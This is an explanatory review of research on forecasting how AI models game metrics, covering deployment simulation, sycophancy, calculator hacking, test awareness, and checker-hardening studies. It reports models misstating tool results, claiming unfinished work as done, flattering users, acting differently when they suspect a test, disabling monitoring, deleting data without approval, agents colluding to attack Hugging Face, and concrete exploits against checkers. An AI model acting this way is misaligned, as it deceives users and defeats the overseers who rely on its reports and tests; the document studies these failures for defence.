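| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Counted in favour of release |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Gave this the most weight |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | Overruled them |
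| A test for sycophancy | No result, because the release process didn't include one | Added one afterwards |

OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, but later called the launch the wrong decision. Based on what it had seen by Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test was poor evidence about this problem because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, then judged the result partly by thumbs-up ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, it raises both the reward and the test score. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but a user who enjoys flattery may choose the flattering answer and use the model more. In its first statement about the failure, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much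 on short-term feedback".

OpenAI could have foreseen that its changes might make GPT-4o more sycophantic. Its staff had discussed that risk for some time, its researchers were already studying related issues such as emotional reliance, and it was predictable that users might give a thumbs-up to flattery. The company also had the means to measure sycophancy. It was harder to predict that this combination of changes would push the model so far, since each one had passed its own test.

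The testers' doubts are harder to assess. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An objection then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 23%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23

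At a 23% risk, the update would still probably be fine. But if a week's delay would do little harm and a bad release would reach hundreds of millions of people, that risk is a good reason to delay and find out what bothered the testers. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

In a week, OpenAI could have collected a few hundred answers from the old and new models and had people grade them for flattery. It could have drawn the prompts from past conversations, which cover what people ask far better than prompts written for a test. But the graders would have needed to know to look for flattery.

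## Rehearsing a release on past conversations

A chatbot company's records of past conversations are a good sample of what people will ask its next model. OpenAI uses its records to rehearse releases through a method called *deployment simulation*. The unreleased model answers real messages from those conversations, and another model counts how often the unreleased one misbehaves. OpenAI described the method in June 2026 and reports results from it in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

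As in the empirical view, the method finds gaming by running the system and examining its behavior, but it does this before any user sees the result. It requires no theory of the metric or of training.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for the monthly payment on a loan, got an answer, and then asked what would happen if the interest rate rose. To simulate a new model's release, Williams and colleagues randomly pick user messages, such as that second question, from recent conversations. They discard everything after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply.

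An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't tracking yet. The team settles on a grading prompt for each kind, whether newly found or already tracked, and a grading model labels every reply. If 20 of 100,000 replies misstate what a tool did, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the grading model applies the same prompts to a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the observed rate with the forecast.

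The team can treat the share of bad replies as a forecast because it picked the messages at random. OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, also use real messages, but ones that earlier models answered badly. A model might fail 10% of these tests and still misbehave only once in 10,000 ordinary replies. To convert the test scores into comparable rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.

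The simulation regenerates only one reply, so it misses how users would respond to the new model, though early experiments with longer simulations didn't give noticeably better forecasts. The main study also excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### How close the forecasts came

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

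Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. Anyone who knows roughly which kinds are common will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for a copy of GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

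The forecasts did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the older tests, Challenging Prompts. But all 13 cases concern prohibited content such as hate or harassment, because the older tests cover nothing else, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where they predicted no change because they had recorded no extremist content from any of the models. Without extremism, the forecasts got 9 of 10 right and the older tests got 7 of 10.

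Some of the other categories are closer to metric gaming, because in them the model makes its work look better than it is. The table shows six of them, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns show how many times too high or too low each forecast was.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
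| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Claims to have finished when it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| States as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 3.2 |

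The rate for tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The last two rows are the main reason the forecasts failed to beat "no change" overall. Without them, the simulation would have had the better likelihood score.

When a category's rate changed a lot, the simulation's forecast was usually closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, only which ones the simulation forecasts will, and those forecasts were unreliable. The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied that six rates would change by a factor of about two or more from GPT-5.2's real rates. They were closer than a forecast of no change for only three of the six.

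One reason is that the simulation is biased. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56 per 100,000, but simulating GPT-5.2 gave about 38. The forecast of 37 for GPT-5.4 therefore looked like a large improvement over GPT-5.2's real rate, but it was nearly the same as GPT-5.2's simulated rate. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63. OpenAI's newer system cards compare one simulation with another, which removes any bias that affects both models equally.

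### Which forecasts were blind

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates were already available. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. The team did not look at the real rates until the next day.

The published results use the April forecasts. These were blind, but a developer could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. A developer could have used the March forecasts, but they didn't clearly beat either baseline. They were slightly worse on average than "no change". They were better than Challenging Prompts, but by a margin that would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

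After seeing the outcomes, the team also found two mistakes in its baselines. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. After the correction, the April forecasts were slightly worse on average than a forecast of "no change", rather than slightly better as they had first seemed.

### Calculator hacking, caught and then missed

OpenAI hadn't been tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. The rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

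Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the real release. The old conversations didn't need to contain examples of the behaviour, as long as they contained questions that led GPT-5.1 to do it. This is good evidence that a developer can discover a new way of gaming a metric before release, but it is a single case, the behaviour was common, and the team already knew about it.

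For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting any new behaviour that appears at least ten times, which is hard to verify when the behaviour is unknown.

Calculator hacking was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, but the simulation implied that it had fallen by about 85%, so a developer would have thought the problem nearly solved.

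An error like this could also hide a new way of gaming a metric. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 simulated replies would contain only three or four examples. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it.

### Separating a poor simulation from changed usage

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with another measurement after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations.

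Suppose the original forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on the new conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 30. Changed usage accounts for a factor of 2, the increase from 10 to 20. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the simulation, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the real rate were 12, the forecast of 10 would look good even though both errors were large.

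For GPT-5.4, the biggest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation produced calculator hacking at a rate of no more than about 4 per 100,000, compared with 35 in real use. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its software for generating replies and the live product's, which it has since corrected. Calculator hacking is probably especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on a browser tool.

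This is encouraging, since a developer can improve a simulation but can't stop users from changing what they ask. However, the four models were closely related and had similar uses. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Rates also change while a model is in use. For the median category, they varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The team drew its messages from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

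A developer can check part of the simulation before release by running the current model on its own past conversations. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, finding none means little unless the same simulation can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

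Improving the simulation can make old forecasts impossible to score. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 56 of 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, and called the method "still experimental". By July OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old simulation and graders until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

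### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Models often recognise purpose-built tests and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also used a monitor to find transcripts in which the model had reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it.

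| Source of transcripts | GPT-5.2 says it is a test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations largely involved people doing schoolwork or informally testing the model.

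A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, as the AIME results show. But in the tests for reward hacking, which a forecaster of metric gaming would most like to rely on, the model usually did reason about oversight, and a monitor judged that this strongly affected its decisions.

A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. If a model suspects a test in a share s of cases, then:

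measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model games 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 99% of the time during evaluation, the measured rate is 2.1%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate is 9.6%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce this error.

The error can also go in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a model may behave carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that the model's awareness of being tested limited the value of the test results.

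### Simulating tools for agents

Deployment simulation is harder for agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and services it used will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the forecast is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools by writing what each would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, for example, the simulator can return the same result, including any error message.

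To test the simulator's realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. If the judge identifies the real ending in some share of pairs and guesses in the rest, that share is:

1 − 2 × (how often the judge chooses the simulated ending)

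So the judge could tell the difference in about 77% of pairs without the aids and in 1% with them. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a newer judge chose the simulated ending about 42% of the time, which means it could tell the difference in roughly 15% of pairs.

One forecast for agents was roughly accurate. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks and predicted more serious misaligned actions than with GPT-5.5, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting data without approval. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use, it found increases of similar size. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, which made the forecast somewhat easier.

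OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks with Astra and found 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. That is a 53% drop, but with counts this small the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. Astra's stated suspicions therefore don't explain its better record, though it may have behaved better because it suspected a test without saying so.

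Realistic simulations can also make models suspect they are being tested. According to one reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post, models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or when a file has changed since they last read it. Both happen in real work, so removing them from the simulation would make the forecast worse.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. Because they work at OpenAI, they were able to compare the results with the models' real rates.

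The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly informative. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on them about as often as it did in deployment, so an outsider running a good audit could have discovered it. In the main study, predictions for three GPT-5-series models were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

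Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the behaviours most relevant to metric gaming. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories that matter most for agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming unfinished work as complete. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so a model had few chances to misuse a tool.

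Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, and without it a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts. Hiding the reasoning from the grader roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, but raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and for those models the ranking based on GPT-5.4's flags nearly matched the Petri ranking. GPT-5.4 might still favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

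### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would still have to notice it during the audit. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day.

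Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where a failure is most likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, and every case falls within an identifiable 1% of them, the rate within that group is 1 in 100,000. A million samples from the group would contain about ten cases. But the developer has to know which conversations to choose, and oversampling doesn't help if the failure depends on a new tool that the old conversations didn't include.

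*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* takes a different approach, which can produce a forecast even if the failure never appears in the sample. A prompt that gets a safe reply today may have a small chance of getting a harmful one tomorrow, because models choose their words partly at random. The researchers measure this chance for each prompt and study how the highest one grows with the number of prompts. If p is the chance for the riskiest of n prompts, they expect that for large n:

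log(1/p) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. In the example below, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces log(1/p) by a third, so the exponent in the last column falls from 6 to 4, then to 2.67.

| Number of prompts | Source | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Measured | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
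| 1,000 | Measured | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | Forecast | 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | Forecast | 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests to Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

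The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts in the example had a chance of 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 340. The method also assumes that the sample is large enough for its ten riskiest prompts to follow the same pattern as the far rarer ones. The researchers never tested forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured, so forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would go well beyond their evidence.

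The method also assumes users will send the same mix of prompts after release. It doesn't account for how people trying to break a model change their prompts when the first ones fail.

Applying this method to metric gaming would take a lot of computation. The researchers could often calculate the chance of one exact sentence directly from the model, without generating any replies. But gaming can take many forms, so a developer would have to generate many replies to each prompt and count how many involve gaming. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the researchers generated at least a million replies, 100 or more for each of 10,000 prompts. A hundred replies to a prompt are too few to reliably detect behavior that has much less than a 1% chance of appearing. The developer would also need to know what to count, so this method could not have predicted calculator hacking before someone had discovered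 it.

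## Whether new gaming routes can be known in advance

OpenAI's audit could have revealed calculator hacking before release, but only by running the model. On the empirical view, no other method would have worked, for three reasons. A gaming route depends on details of the task that nobody has listed. Stronger systems find routes that weaker ones can't, so tests on earlier systems miss them. When a developer closes one loophole, systems exploit another.

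### Details that nobody listed

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. Models told to cheat installed empty packages with the right names, ran a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Predicting these three routes would have required knowing what the checker read and everything the agent could change on that computer.

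Researchers who deliberately design flawed rewards can still be surprised by how agents exploit them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, designed nine flawed rewards to study gaming. One rewarded a plane in an Atari game for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

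One argument that new gaming routes can be known in advance is that they fall into recurring families. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated search of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which found 219 flaws in eight classes. The small number of classes proves little, since broad enough classes would cover any flaw. A better test would be to define the classes first and then count how many flaws in a new benchmark fall outside them.

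Stronger evidence comes from repairs that work on more than one task. Zhong and colleagues had models repair the checkers for KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors, and let them share their repairs. The final checker for one task blocked every attack in a collection of publicly reported exploits, even though all of its new defences came from work on 13 other tasks. But KernelBench tasks share one checker, which makes a repair easy to transfer. On Terminal Bench, where agents do varied work through a command line, the same approach reduced the success rate of publicly reported attacks only from 50% to 39%.

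### Routes that only stronger systems find

Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulated settings: driving on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely an agent could adjust its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often scored higher on the metric and lower on the intended goal. In four of the five cases where performance on the goal declined, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

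In one of these cases, the goal was short journeys and the metric was average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose merging would slow all 20 cars to 28 metres per second. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is higher, at 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

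A forecaster extending the trend from the smaller networks would have missed this change. The correlation between the metric and the goal was also an unreliable warning sign, because it usually stayed positive even when gaming occurred. Every reported detector that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent did about as well as guessing on at least one task.

Those agents were tiny by current standards, and the evidence for sudden jumps in language models is thinner. In the coding experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that hardly gamed the tests also showed little knowledge of how to fool its grader. Results from only a handful of model sizes aren't enough to tell a sudden jump from a steep but continuous increase.

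There is better evidence that stronger models can find more loopholes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had two Claude models attack the same 49 software-repair tasks. An attack succeeded if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 or 29 in each of three runs. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, but the ratio is about the same if we count only differences on cases that the bug report describes (4 tasks compared with about 11). Both models saw part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 16 tasks.

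These models had instructions to cheat, and the pattern is different when models do ordinary work. *SpecBench* (2026) compares a coding agent's scores on tests it can see with its scores on hidden tests. More capable models gamed less by this measure, though even the strongest had a gap between the two scores. Ordinary mistakes can also produce a gap, so the trend may partly reflect stronger models making fewer mistakes. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in gaming over time, but couldn't rule out that gaming had moved to harder problems. More capable models therefore have more possible routes to gaming, but don't necessarily use them more often.

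Some apparent jumps may also come from the choice of measure. Suppose a route has ten steps, and a model completes each one with the same probability:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

A forecaster who counts only completed routes sees almost nothing and then a surge, though measuring single steps would show steady progress. The 2025 forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* similarly predicts that difficult kinds of gaming will become more common once models are capable enough to carry them out. But a forecaster has to know a route, or at least its likely steps, to choose what to measure. Measuring steps can therefore show when models are getting close to completing a known route, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

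### Whether repairs move gaming elsewhere

AI companies train agents in *environments*, which are practice tasks with their own tools and automatic scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard it has become to keep these environments free of loopholes. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of gaming. The model had been earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

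By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Gaming and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems including gaming, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and allowed them back only once someone had fixed them. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings, and other flawed environments went undetected.

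This is evidence that loopholes can appear faster than people repair them, but not that repairs cause new ones. Much of the pressure came from the number of new environments, and a company could reduce that pressure by building fewer environments or hiring more reviewers. The honesty reward is closer to what the empirical view predicts, because a reward meant to improve the model's behaviour became a target for gaming.

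In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone keeps closing loopholes. One model attacks a task's checker, another repairs it, and the first attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. A repair counts only if honest solutions still pass. On one task, the attacker replaced the answer-comparison function with one that did nothing. After the repair, it overwrote the new comparison function. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the run early.

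The attacking and repairing model was GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attack 102 Terminal Bench tasks at different stages of the process:

| State of the checkers | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without seeing the checker's code | Attacks that succeed after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Moved to a separate workspace | 94% | 30% | 96% |
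| After 2 rounds | 93% | 18% | 77% |
| After 5 rounds | 92% | 13% | 73% |
| After 10 rounds | 92% | 13% | 67% |
| After 15 rounds | 91% | 12% | 63% |

The success rates fell, so closing loopholes does reduce gaming rather than only moving it elsewhere. But the rate hardly changed after the fifth round for attackers who couldn't see the code, and attackers who could read it still succeeded more than half the time after the fifteenth.

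People who hold the structural position also expect gaming to shift to a new route after a repair, so the disagreement is over how precisely anyone can predict that route. In the example above, most of the attacks interfered with how the tests ran. Someone who had seen the first attack could have guessed the general type of the next one, but probably not which function it would target.

### What people had foreseen before the 2026 incidents

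In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Many found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

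Some of this behavior was foreseeable in general terms. METR had reported a year earlier that o3 tampered with its scoring, and researchers had built a benchmark around impossible tasks because a model can pass them only by cheating. The cooperation among agents was harder to foresee. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the others.

The route also depended on the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to compute the hidden string for any task. As METR understands it, submitting that string would have been enough. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the string. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. An analyst who examined the real scorer would have predicted the simple route and would have had no reason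 to expect an attack on another company.

A defender of the structural position could reply that the agents' beliefs were predictable too, since anyone could read the same paper. That is a fair point, but it means a forecaster has to examine what a system is likely to believe about its metric as well as how the metric works. (METR's account has limits of its own. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They didn't investigate what OpenAI's staff had expected.)

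Anthropic has been more explicit about what it foresaw. In four incidents, Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises gained access to real systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". The testing had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no permitted solution. But Anthropic had already seen models show milder forms of the same faults, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing and pursuing a task despite possible harm, so it concluded that the incidents weren't a new kind of misalignment.

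People can call almost any incident foreseen if the predicted category is broad enough. A stricter test is whether the forecast would have justified doing something differently. In this case it would have, because anyone who expects agents to look outside an impossible task for a solution has a reason to check that every task is solvable and that the network is closed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do both. But the company had known about the milder faults without knowing how severe the behaviour could become.

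### Predicting the tendency instead of the route

A developer who can't predict a gaming route may still be able to predict how hard a model will look for one. *Reward-seeking* is the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by changing those beliefs.

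They wrote two sets of fictional documents and trained a copy of the model on each. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference between the copies shows how strongly the model follows the grader:

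grader gap = promises broken when the grader rewards completion − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

The gap was 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an early checkpoint of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late one. The model had become much more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may recognise a test when the prompt states a grader's preference.

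They also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards. On a harmless choice between two coding styles, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. So training the model to game its rewards had made it follow the grader even where there was nothing to cheat on. The increase was much smaller for another model that Redwood had trained the same way.

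Anthropic also found that gaming spread from particular loopholes to general behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where gaming had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. No ordinary model that Anthropic tested did so to the same degree. A developer might therefore forecast a model's general tendency to game from the share of flawed environments in its training, without knowing which loopholes the model will meet later.

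This reply is limited because the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in some settings but not others. They also didn't test whether a checkpoint's gap predicts how often the finished model will exploit unfamiliar loopholes. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that some models game a metric out of habit, without considering the grader, for example by always skipping difficult tests. Past cases may be a good guide to such a model's next route, but a strong reward-seeker's next route probably depends more on what the new environment allows.

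### Searching for loopholes before release

Even if people can learn routes only by running a system, they can run it before release and tell it to cheat. Zhong and colleagues had three models attack 1,968 tasks without seeing the checkers' code, and found 323 that a model could game. (Zeng and colleagues report the same number of successful attacks but count 409 gameable tasks out of 1,860. The two papers seem to treat overlapping tasks differently, so neither percentage is precise.)

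More information can partly make up for a searcher's lack of ability. KernelBench scores a program by dividing a reference program's running time by the program's own. A model that could read the checker's code found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work, which produced a reported speed-up of more than 90,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to that code found this route.

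Companies have begun to use such searches before training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that looked for loopholes in environments for the company's new models. The agent found many routes that Xiaomi hadn't seen before, and it found more after each round of repairs. Xiaomi kept searching and repairing until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.

The results show both how much these searches achieve and how much they leave behind:

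| Search or repair | What it achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, three benchmarks | No successful attack in three attempts on 201 of 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could originally game | At least one success on each of the other 94 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | New attacks by a stronger model fell from 39% to 17% | 39% of publicly reported attacks still worked |
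| SWE-bench Pro V2, in Rajan | Its maintainers repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' work | A later search gamed 23 of 100 sampled tasks |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | The search agent found no further exploits | Confirmed gaming in up to 2% of attempts during training |

Three failed attacks don't prove that a task is safe. If each attack has a 20% chance of success, all three will fail about half the time. Even a gaming rate just under 2% would produce up to 500 gamed attempts per step in Xiaomi's training, where each step used about 25,000 attempts, although Xiaomi removed the reward from those it confirmed as gamed.

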